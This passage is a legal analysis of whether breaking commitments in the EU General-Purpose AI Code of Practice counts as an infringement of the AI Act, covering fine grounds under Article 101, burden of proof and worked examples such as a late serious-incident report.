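# Legal consequences of breaching commitments in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

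## What is the Code, and which legal duties does it serve?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies can make about how they document their models, handle copyright and manage serious risks. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help companies show that they comply with a binding law, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The Code sets no fines of its own. Those come from the AI Act, so the consequences of breaking a commitment depend on how the two texts connect. By early December 2026 the Commission had published no decision fining a company under the rules for general-purpose models, so for now the consequences have to be worked out from the legal texts and the Commission's own statements.

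### Which models and which companies

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A chatbot is a system, and the model is the trained network inside it. The same model may also power a coding tool, a search engine and another company's customer service desk. The amended Article 3, set out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

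Because "significant generality" is hard to measure, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also gives an indicative threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) used to train the model.

The duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A company that does this is a provider whether or not it charges for the model, and wherever it is based.

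Providers of a smaller group of models have extra duties because those models pose "systemic risk". The AI Act defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the model's reach or from harm to, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this group if technical evaluation shows that it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the article word for word from the consolidated law of 27 July 2026. The law presumes high-impact capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the indicative figure for a general-purpose model. The Commission can amend this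 threshold as technology changes and is reviewing it.

### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties under Article 53(1). In the consolidated wording that the European Commission's *Article 53* displays, and put more plainly here, the provider must:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, covering training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
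- give companies that want to build the model into their own products enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the AI Act;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting the notices by which rightsholders reserve their works from text and data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

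The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The two are hard to separate legally, because Article 3 treats any reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, and the Commission decides on fines. Providers must also cooperate with the Commission and national authorities as necessary.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the architecture and the information on use. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

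Article 55(1) adds four more duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it fail or misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from developing the model, releasing it or using it;
- track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities;
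- protect both the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Nearly all of these duties are open-ended. For example, the Act does not specify how much detail is "sufficiently detailed" or how many days make an "undue delay". Two annexes set the minimum contents of the documentation, but for most of the rest, providers have to guess what the Commission will accept. The Code exists largely to reduce that guesswork.

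### Three chapters, and promises at two levels

Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the AI Office encourages and facilitates codes of practice that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Work on the General-Purpose AI Code started in July 2024, and thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting through three rounds of consultation. The process had more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and national governments, according to the European Commission's general questions and answers on the Code.

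The Code has three separately authored chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter is meant for the few providers of models with systemic risk, although other providers may sign it if they specify which of their models it will cover.

Each chapter contains commitments, and each commitment is divided into measures. A commitment is a promise in general terms, usually close to the wording of the AI Act, and its measures describe what the company will do. Transparency has one commitment and three measures, Copyright has one commitment and five measures, and Safety and Security has ten commitments and many more measures. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists them all. The European Commission published the full text as *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and an example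 from each chapter shows how commitments and measures differ.

In the Transparency chapter, signatories commit to documenting their models and passing relevant information to companies that build on them. Measure 1.2 adds a 14-day limit that is not in Article 53 of the AI Act. If such a company asks for further information it needs, the signatory will supply it within a reasonable time and, barring exceptional circumstances, no later than 14 days after the request.

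The Copyright chapter commits signatories to draw up, keep up to date and implement a copyright policy. Under Measure 1.3, they promise, among other things, that their web crawlers (programs that collect pages for training data) will read and follow robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers where they may not go. The AI Act itself refers only to identifying and complying with reservations of rights "through state-of-the-art technologies".

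The first commitment in the Safety and Security chapter is to adopt a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how the company assesses its models' systemic risks and keeps those risks acceptable. Measure 1.4 does not require signatories to publish the framework, but they commit to giving the AI Office unredacted access within five business days of confirming it. Article 55 of the AI Act does not mention a framework or a five-day deadline.

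In all these cases the measure is more precise than the duty it serves. A signatory can therefore miss a deadline that is in the Code but not in the AI Act, which does not necessarily mean it has broken the law. The Commission says the Code "does not impose obligations" and neither creates new duties nor extends existing ones.

The Code contains both commitments and recommendations. The words "commit" and "will" mark what signatories have undertaken to do. Signatories "are encouraged" to take other steps, such as publishing a summary of their copyright policy, so a company that doesn't publish one has not broken a commitment.

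The Code also does not cover every duty in Article 53. The Transparency commitment serves the two documentation duties and the Copyright commitment serves the duty to have a copyright policy, but no commitment serves the duty to publish a training-data summary. The AI Office provides a template for that summary. A signatory could keep every commitment in the Code and still violate the AI Act by failing to publish it. The Code does not cover Article 54 either, which requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the Union before placing a model on the market.

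### Who has signed, and how

To sign the Code, a provider, or a company that may become one, completes a Signatory Form and emails it to the AI Office. In its guidance on signing, the European Commission (2025) asks that the form be signed by someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive. There is no deadline, though the Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025. If the AI Office updates the Code, it will invite signatories to sign the new version, which suggests that a revision does not bind them automatically.

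On 1 August 2025, Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews that the Code had about 26 initial signatories. The current list, on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, is shorter. It names 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Cohere. The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to keep their application of the Code consistent.

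xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and so has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta is not on the list at all, and nor are the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Staying away does not release any provider from the AI Act. Articles 53 and 55 apply to signatories and non-signatories alike, and the signature changes only how a company goes about proving that it complies.

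### What a signature is good for

The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of EU member state representatives, found the Code adequate in August 2025. This assessment allowed providers to rely on the Code under the AI Act.

Article 53(4) allows a provider to rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" with the general duties until a harmonised standard is published. Article 55(2) contains a nearly identical rule for the additional duties on models with systemic risk. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Under both articles, a provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor complies with such a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

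A provider that complied with a harmonised standard would get a presumption of conformity, which means the law would treat it as meeting the duties the standard covers. Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 attaches that presumption to a code of practice. The Code's objectives state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with those articles.

The EU's legislators confirmed this in July 2026, when they amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Recital 41 in its preamble says that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity. For that reason, the legislators removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity across the EU.

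Although the amendment removed the formal approval procedure, Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code. Read literally, this wording could cast doubt on whether anyone can rely on the Code at all. Under Recital 41, however, providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate, which include this one. (The recital cites Article 54(2) but evidently means Article 55(2); Article 54 is about representatives.) A recital is not binding in the way an article is, but it is a strong guide to what the legislators meant, and the Commission treats the Code as a valid way to demonstrate compliance.

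The main practical benefit of signing is in how the Commission supervises the company. The Commission has said that, for companies that adhere to the Code, it will focus its enforcement on monitoring whether they keep to it. Other companies must report their measures to the AI Office and explain why these are enough. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing their measures with those in the Code. It also warns non-signatories to expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that refused to sign it, and a signatory that stops following it should still expect the AI Office to ask how it meets its legal duties.

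### Three dates

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025 under Article 113 (consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). Article 101, which empowers the Commission to fine providers of these models, applies only from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have a separate deadline. The Digital Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act, chiefly the rules for high-risk systems, but did not change these three dates.

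| Date | What it means for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties in Articles 53 and 55 begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine providers begins to apply |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for older models to comply |

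## Is breaking a commitment itself an infringement of the AI Act?

Breaking a commitment in the Code is almost certainly not in itself an infringement of the AI Act. Article 101 of the Act lists the grounds on which the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models, and breaking a commitment in the Code is not one of them. No court has ruled on the question and no published Commission decision has depended on it, so this answer is based on the wording of the Act and on how EU courts treat penalties in general.

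The answer determines what the Commission must prove. Suppose a company building a customer service tool asks a signatory for information about its model and waits 20 days for a reply. Barring exceptional circumstances, the signatory has missed the 14-day limit in Measure 1.2 of the Transparency chapter. If missing that limit were itself an infringement, the Commission could prove its case with the dates of the request and the reply. If it isn't, the Commission must show that the signatory breached Article 53(1)(b), which sets no number of days, and the signatory could argue that 20 days was soon enough.

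Some conduct both breaks a commitment and violates the Act. A signatory whose web crawlers ignore robots.txt breaks Measure 1.3 of the Copyright chapter, and it may also violate Article 53(1)(c), which requires a policy for identifying and respecting rightsholders' reservations. But any fine would be for violating Article 53, and a provider that never signed the Code could receive the same fine for the same conduct.

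### The four grounds in Article 101

Under Article 101(1), in the consolidated wording on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission may fine a provider that, on purpose or through negligence, has:

- (a) violated "the relevant provisions of this Regulation";
- (b) not complied when the Commission asked for documents or information under Article 91, or given it information that is wrong, incomplete or misleading;
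- (c) not carried out a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93;
- (d) not provided the access that the Commission needs to evaluate a model under Article 92.

The list of four grounds in Article 101(1) is closed, because it has no words such as "in particular" that would leave room for others. Article 75c, which the Digital Omnibus added in July 2026 for certain AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, does introduce its list of finable conduct with "In particular", as the text on EUR-Lex shows. Article 101(1) mentions codes of practice only after the four grounds, in a sentence about setting the amount of a fine. That sentence applies only once the Commission has a ground for the fine.

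Ground (a) is the widest, but "this Regulation" means the AI Act, and the Code is a separate document. Independent experts drafted the Code, the European Parliament and the Council never voted on it, and no article or annex of the Act incorporates its text.

The first half of ground (b) covers requests under Article 91, but the second half, on misleading information, does not expressly require the Commission to have asked for the information. Signatories of the Safety and Security chapter send the AI Office their frameworks and other material because they have promised to. If a framework contained misleading information, the Commission might argue that ground (b) applied even though it had made no formal request.

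The surrounding text suggests that the fine applies only to answers to requests, since Article 91(4) requires each request to warn the provider about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The equivalent rule in Article 75c covers only information supplied "in reply to a request", though the Commission could point out that Article 101 lacks those words. On either reading, the company would be fined for misleading the Commission. A signatory that sent no framework would break its commitment, but it would not fall under ground (b) until it ignored a request.

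Ground (c) is easy to misread because the Code also uses the word "measure". The measures in Article 93 are steps the Commission requests from a particular provider, such as taking action to comply with Articles 53 and 54 or withdrawing a model from the market. The Commission could ask a provider to do what a measure in the Code describes, and could fine the provider for refusing. But the request, rather than the Code, would bind the provider, and the Commission could send the same request to a company that had never signed the Code.

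Ground (d) covers access for the Commission, including any independent experts it appoints. Signatories of the Safety and Security chapter also promise free access for independent external evaluators, which *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) summarises under Measure 3.5. A signatory that refused those evaluators access would break the commitment without giving the Commission this ground for a fine.

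The Commission's investigative and corrective powers also concern compliance with the AI Act, and the provisions granting them do not mention a code. The Commission can request information to assess compliance "with this Regulation", evaluate a model to check compliance with "obligations under this Regulation", and request measures to comply with the duties in Articles 53 and 54. It has also stated that the Code "does not impose obligations", which would be hard to reconcile with a fine for breaking the Code alone.

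### Penalties need a clear legal basis

The Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the EU's institutions, makes it even harder to read Article 101 broadly. Under Article 49 of the Charter, nobody can be guilty of a criminal offence for conduct that was not an offence at the time. The Commission's fines are administrative, but the Court of Justice has applied the principle beyond criminal law. In *Könecke*, an agricultural case from 1984, it held that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. It has since applied the principle to the Commission's fines in competition cases, which are also capped at a percentage of turnover. Under this principle, a company must be able to work out, with a lawyer's help if necessary, what conduct exposes it to a fine.

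A signatory could hardly claim that it lacked warning, since it has read and signed the Code, and "14 days" is much clearer than anything in Article 53. If legality required only fair notice, a fine for missing the deadline might satisfy it.

However, the principle also covers who can decide what is punishable. In the EU that is the legislature, or the Commission where the legislature has given it the power. Nothing in the AI Act allows the thirteen experts who drafted the voluntary Code to create finable offences, or allows a company to make itself liable for new ones by signing it.

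EU courts sometimes read penalty rules broadly. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court of Justice upheld fines on a consultancy that had helped to run cartels, although it did not trade in the cartels' products. The consultancy argued that it could not have foreseen the fines. The Court disagreed, because the Treaty's ban on anti-competitive agreements was broad enough to cover a firm that actively helped a cartel.

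The Commission could cite *AC-Treuhand* if a provider disputed the scope of Article 53 or 55. The judgment would be much less help in arguing that breaching the Code is itself an infringement, because the Court was interpreting an existing ban, whereas the Commission would need the words "this Regulation" to cover a text outside the Regulation.

### The case for treating a breach as an infringement

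There is a serious argument that breaking a commitment does infringe the Act. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, Article 89(1) allows the AI Office to monitor providers' compliance with the Act, "including their adherence to approved codes of practice". The word "including" suggests that adherence to a code is part of compliance. Article 88 gives the Commission the exclusive power to enforce Chapter V, which contains Article 56 on codes of practice. The phrase "relevant provisions" in Article 101 is broad and could include Article 56. On this view, companies are free not to sign, but those that sign must keep their commitments, much as with a contract.

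The weakness of the argument is that Article 89(1) only gives the AI Office a power to monitor and requires nothing of providers. The power is also recent, with a starting date of 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89*. A simpler explanation for the word "including" is that signatories use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, so the AI Office needs to know whether they are following it. Article 89(2) allows companies that build on a model to complain about its provider, but they must allege an infringement of the Act and identify the provisions concerned. A complaint that cited only the Code would not meet those conditions.

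The comparison with a contract also has an awkward result. A signatory could be fined for replying to a request on day 15, while a competitor that had refused to sign could reply on day 15 without a fine. Legislators are free to set up such a system, but it would discourage companies from signing, and under Article 56 the AI Office encourages codes and invites providers to join them.

#### Who has duties under Article 56?

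Article 56 contains much mandatory language about codes. For example, the AI Office and the AI Board "shall aim to ensure" that codes contain commitments or measures, with performance indicators where appropriate. Under Article 56(5), the AI Office must also aim to ensure that participants report regularly on how they are implementing their commitments and on the results. This mandatory language is the best evidence that the legislators wanted signatories to take their commitments seriously.

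But each "shall" in the article applies to an EU body. The AI Office must aim for regular reporting by signatories, though the signatories themselves have no duty to report. Since the article requires nothing of providers, they can hardly infringe it.

Article 56(9) also allowed the Commission to make detailed rules binding in some circumstances. If the drafters had not finished a code by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office had found it inadequate, the Commission could have set "common rules" for carrying out Articles 53 and 55 through an implementing act, a binding legal measure adopted under supervision by the member states. A provider that ignored such rules would have been in a much weaker position than one that breaks a commitment. The drafters did finish a code, and the Commission found it adequate.

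The Digital Omnibus amended Article 56 without attaching a penalty to breaking a code. It changed only paragraph 6, under which the Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, "taking utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion. Previously the AI Office and the Board made that assessment together. The amendment also ended approval of codes by implementing act.

The final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) shows that the legislators had the opportunity to make breaking a commitment punishable. Their amendments skip from Article 77 to Article 95 and from Article 99 to Article 111, leaving Articles 89, 93 and 101 unchanged. They revised the rules on codes and added a new ground for fines to Article 99, which covers penalties for other companies under the Act, but they did not connect the two. This omission is not conclusive, but it is hard to explain if they thought that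 breaking a commitment should be punishable.

#### Does a broken commitment trigger another duty?

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) provide a better argument than Article 56, because they do place a duty on providers and the argument doesn't need a broad reading of "relevant provisions". Providers that follow neither a code nor a harmonised standard must show alternative adequate means of compliance. A signatory that breaks its commitments has arguably stopped adhering to the Code. It must then show that it complies in some other way, and if it can't, it has infringed a provision of the Act.

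Breaching a commitment is still not in itself an infringement of the Act. The Act does not define adherence, and it would be harsh to conclude that a company no longer adheres to a Code with twelve commitments because it answered one email late. Even a signatory that had abandoned a whole chapter could try to show that its own methods were adequate. If they were, the Commission would have no grounds for a fine under these provisions. The breach does prompt the Commission to ask how the company complies, and the company must then be able to explain.

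#### The Commission's own wording

The Commission has not always distinguished the Code's commitments from duties under the AI Act. In its general questions and answers on the Code, it promises that, during the first year, the AI Office will not treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they did not carry out every one immediately after signing, and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". This seems to imply that, after that year, the AI Office could accuse a signatory in the same position of both breaking its commitments and violating the Act. The promise was still on the page when it was last updated on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the power to fine began to apply.

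This wording probably does not mean that breaking a commitment is itself an infringement. A company that had not carried out the Transparency commitment in August 2025 had probably not met its documentation duties in full either, so it made sense for the Commission to reassure it on both points. The same answer warns that from 2 August 2026 the Commission will enforce "all obligations for providers" with fines, but a few lines earlier the Commission states that the Code imposes no obligations. Nor can the Commission create an infringement in a set of questions and answers, since the Court of Justice has final authority over what the Act means. The wording does suggest that the AI Office may look for an infringement wherever it finds a broken commitment.

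The Code's Transparency commitment, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, begins "In order to fulfil the obligations in Article 53(1), points (a) and (b)". This phrase only gives the commitment's purpose, though the Commission might argue that a company that signs the Code accepts that those obligations require the measures. A cautious company may well promise to answer within 14 days so that nobody can accuse it of being slow, without accepting that the law sets the same deadline.

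### Is the Code an "approved" code?

Another difficulty with the argument from Article 89(1) is that it applies only to "approved" codes. People have used that word loosely. For instance, *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, a blog post from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that helped with the drafting process, reported that the AI Board and the Commission had approved the Code.

The Commission issued an opinion on the Code on 1 August 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the opinion concluded that the Code met the adequacy requirements of Article 56(6) and noted that the Board would issue a separate assessment. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, which covers the same opinion, still calls the Code non-binding.

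At the time, the Act treated approval as a step beyond adequacy. Article 56(6) provided for an assessment of adequacy and separately allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" in the EU. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also mentioned approval by implementing act, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. There is no sign that the Commission ever took this step for the Code, so in August 2025 the Code was adequate but, strictly speaking, not approved.

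The Omnibus then abolished the approval procedure, but the word "approved" remains in Article 89(1), as it does in Articles 53(4) and 55(2). Read literally, Article 89(1) would now give the AI Office no express power to monitor adherence to any code.

A court would probably avoid that result. EU judges prefer readings that give a provision some effect, and Recital 41 of the Omnibus supports such a reading here. The first sentence of Article 55(2) also lets providers rely on codes "within the meaning of Article 56", without requiring approval. The sensible reading is that an adequate code now counts as an approved one, including for monitoring. A signatory that objected to monitoring because of the word "approved" would gain little, since the AI Office can monitor compliance with the Act even without an approved code.

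Abolishing the procedure matters more for fines. If the Commission had approved the Code by implementing act, it could have argued that general validity made the commitments something like law. That argument would have been open to challenge, because the Act never explained what general validity meant for a company that broke a code, but the Commission would have had a binding EU measure to cite. Since July 2026 it has been unable to obtain one by approving a code.

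### What lawyers and scholars have written

Commentators have mostly assumed that the Code is voluntary, without arguing the point at length. Among law firms, Jones Day's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) links fines to infringement of the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and treats the Code as a strong framework for demonstrating compliance that still leaves some regulatory risk. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) likewise describes the Code as a voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. The legal scholars Micklitz and Sartor divide EU AI policy into layers of norms and put codes of practice in a different layer from "Binding Requirements". These sources are consistent with the view that breaching a commitment is not itself an infringement of the Act, but none of them discusses a signatory that has broken one.

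A company from outside the EU has to obey the AI Act and any other EU law that applies to it, but it does not have to sign or follow the Code. The Act expressly allows providers to comply by other means, and Meta has not signed the Code. Some summaries give a different impression. Digital Policy Alert writes that providers "must" conduct testing under the Safety and Security chapter. Kyrychenko and colleagues call the Code "voluntary guidance", but they overstate its force when they write that companies from outside the EU must comply with all its requirements to access the EU market.

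### How legislators write the rule when they want it

Other provisions of EU law expressly penalise companies for breaking commitments. Under the new Article 75b in the Digital Omnibus, a company under investigation over certain AI systems can offer commitments to the AI Office, which may make them binding by decision. Article 75c(4) then allows fines for infringing the Act, in point (a), and for failing to comply with a binding commitment, in point (c). Article 74 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has a similar pair of grounds, listing breaches of binding commitments separately from infringements of the "relevant provisions of this Regulation".

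If that phrase already covered broken promises, the legislators would not have needed the separate entry. The promises in both laws also become enforceable only after a formal decision addressed to the company, and signing the Code does not lead to such a decision.

California has gone further. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The strictest rules apply to large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Such a developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and must comply with it. A developer's failure to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" is a separate ground for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's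 Attorney General can seek.

Several signatories of the Code are large enough for both regimes to matter to them. Suppose one of them releases a model without an internal sign-off that its published framework requires. In California, the Attorney General would need to show that the company did not do what the framework required. In the EU, the company would have broken its commitment to implement its Safety and Security Framework, but the Commission would have to show that, without the sign-off, the company failed to meet a duty in Article 55, such as the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. That could be difficult if the company had tested the model thoroughly and only the sign-off was missing. If the Commission succeeded, the fine could be far larger than in California: up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

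## What does a broken commitment prove?

A broken commitment is stronger evidence that a signatory infringed the AI Act when the commitment closely matches a duty in the Act. For example, a signatory that broke its commitment to document its model has almost certainly violated Article 53 too. But no article of the Act mentions deciding which executive oversees systemic risk, so if a signatory broke that commitment, the Commission would need further evidence before it could fine the company.

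No court or published Commission decision has addressed this question either. But EU competition law offers some guidance, because the courts have reviewed the Commission's fines in that field for decades.

### Why the Commission starts with the Code

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out a plan to focus enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. An official can therefore start with fairly simple questions, such as whether a signatory has submitted its safety framework and completed its documentation. Judging from scratch whether a company has adequately mitigated systemic risk is much harder. Checking adherence to the Code will be the usual route for the most advanced models, since most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it, according to the European Commission's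 *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

A signatory that keeps its commitments has a good but not conclusive answer when the AI Office asks how it complies with the Act. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the Code "cannot discharge a duty" and only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity. The European Commission (2025) confirms this in its guidelines. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) incorrectly states that complying with the Code gives a provider a presumption of conformity with the corresponding parts of the Act.

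Because the Code doesn't give a presumption of compliance, a signatory that breaks a commitment loses a piece of evidence in its favour, but the Commission must still prove the same things to fine it. If the Code did give a presumption, the Commission would have to disprove compliance for as long as the company kept its commitments, and a breach would remove that protection.

The loss should also be limited to the duty that the commitment serves. Under the guidelines, a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the Code's benefits "in that respect", and the same logic should apply to a single broken commitment. For example, a signatory's late reply to a customer's request for information has no bearing on its cybersecurity. This narrower reading is more sensible, although Article 53(4) refers to providers "who do not adhere to an approved code of practice", as if adherence were all or nothing.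 However, a company that broke commitments in several areas would give the AI Office good reason to check the others.

### Who has to prove what

During ordinary supervision, a signatory that relies on the Code must be able to show that it follows the Code. In Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter, signatories promise to keep track of their main processes and decisions on systemic risk so that they can prove their adherence to the Code if the AI Office requests it. A company that cannot produce such records can hardly expect the AI Office to accept the Code as its demonstration of compliance.

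But if the Commission wants to use the breach to support a fine, it has to prove the breach like any other fact. That is easy when the measure contains a date and much harder when it calls for "appropriate" mitigations, as many measures in the Safety and Security chapter do.

If a provider fails to demonstrate compliance through the code, it "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", according to the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act. The provider must therefore explain what it did instead and why that was enough.

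The Commission must prove the infringement itself. Under Article 101, it may fine a provider when it "finds" that the provider intentionally or negligently did something on a closed list. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. Article 101 does not mention the burden of proof, but Article 48 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees the presumption of innocence, and the Court of Justice applied that presumption to competition fines in *Hüls* (1999). The Court would probably do the same for fines under the AI Act, which have a similar structure and can be similarly large.

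#### What if the provider has no good answer?

The law is unsettled on whether a signatory that breaks a commitment, and then fails to show that it complied in another way, has committed an infringement by that failure alone. A strict reading of "shall demonstrate" suggests that it has. On that reading, the Commission would not have to prove that the signatory had managed its risks badly or kept poor records.

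Competition law offers some support for placing a burden of proof on companies. Under Regulation 1/2003, which governs the Commission's competition cases, the authority must prove that an agreement restricts competition. A company that claims the agreement's benefits outweigh the harm must prove that claim, but only after the authority has proved the restriction. The strict reading of the AI Act would place the burden on the company without requiring the authority to prove anything first, and it would apply equally to companies that had never signed the Code.

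On a milder reading, the sentence obliges the provider to give an explanation but leaves the final burden of proof with the Commission. EU courts are used to this arrangement. In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), a cement cartel case, the Court of Justice held that one side's evidence may be strong enough to require an explanation from the other, and that if none is given, the court may treat the point as proved. Applied to the Code, this would mean that the Commission could rely on a provider's silence only if the broken commitment and the other evidence already pointed to an infringement.

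The milder reading is more likely to prevail because it gives the words "shall demonstrate" a real effect without making companies prove their innocence. But a signatory that had broken a commitment would take a considerable risk by staying silent, especially because providers have a duty to cooperate with the Commission.

#### Intention and negligence

The Commission must also show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A broken commitment can help show this even when it is weak evidence of the infringement itself, because a company that promised in writing to document its models cannot easily claim it did not know it had to.

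The argument is weaker where the Code goes further than the Act. A company that misses a deadline found only in the Code may have been careless about the Code while paying close attention to its legal duties.

### How close is the commitment to the Act?

The type of commitment breached is a good guide to how much the Commission can infer from the breach. Some commitments restate a duty in nearly the same words as the Act. Some set a figure, usually a number of days, for a standard that the Act leaves open. Others describe one method of achieving a result that the Act requires, where other methods might work as well. The Code does not label its commitments by type, and a single measure can combine several types.

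#### Restating a duty: missing model documentation

Article 53(1)(a) of the Act requires technical documentation that contains at least the information listed in Annex XI. In Measure 1.1 of the Code's Transparency chapter, signatories commit to documenting at least everything in the Model Documentation Form by the time they place a model on the market. The form includes entries for the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, and the computing power and energy used in training.

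Suppose a signatory releases a new model in September 2026. In November the AI Office asks for the documentation, and the company admits it has none. The company has broken Measure 1.1, but the same facts are enough to show a violation of Article 53(1)(a), so the Commission could write its decision without mentioning the Code.

Alternative means are little help to this company, because the Act requires the documentation itself. Proof that the model was safe, or that the engineers could have answered any question about it, would not be a defence. The company would have a defence if the information existed in another format, because the Act prescribes no format and the Code makes use of its own form optional. It would also have a defence if its model qualified for the open-source exemption, because neither the Act's duty nor the Code's measure would then apply.

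Even in this area the Code and the Act do not match exactly. The form asks for the number of parameters in the model to at least two significant figures. Measure 1.1 also includes a promise to keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release. Article 53(1)(a) has no such period. (Article 54 makes the EU representative of a foreign provider keep a copy of the documentation for ten years, but it does not mention superseded versions.)

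A signatory that leaves a box blank in its model documentation, or deletes an old version of it, has broken its commitment without necessarily infringing the Act. The Commission would have to check whether Annex XI of the Act also requires the missing item. Annex XI covers energy consumption, for example, so a company that made no attempt to estimate it would face problems under both the Code and the Act.

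#### Putting a figure on a standard: a late incident report

Article 55(1)(c), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Measure 9.3 of the Safety and Security chapter, as published by the European Commission, replaces that open standard with four deadlines for an initial report. The deadlines run from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved.

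| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

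Except in exceptional circumstances, the deadlines apply even if the model was only indirectly involved or the signatory only suspects a causal link with reasonable likelihood. The signatory also promises to update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and to submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

Suppose a signatory learns on 1 October of a serious cybersecurity breach in which attackers used its model to break into a retailer's network and steal customer records. Its initial report is due by 6 October, but it reports on 13 October. Unless the circumstances were exceptional, it has broken Measure 9.3 by reporting a week late. To establish an infringement, the Commission would have to show that a delay of 12 days was "undue".

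The Commission would have a decent case. The initial report covers basic matters such as the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. Signatories can leave the analysis of root causes for later and record what they do not yet know, so an extra week seems hard to justify. The industry also helped to shape the Code that sets the deadline, and many leading companies have signed it, which is good evidence that five days is feasible.

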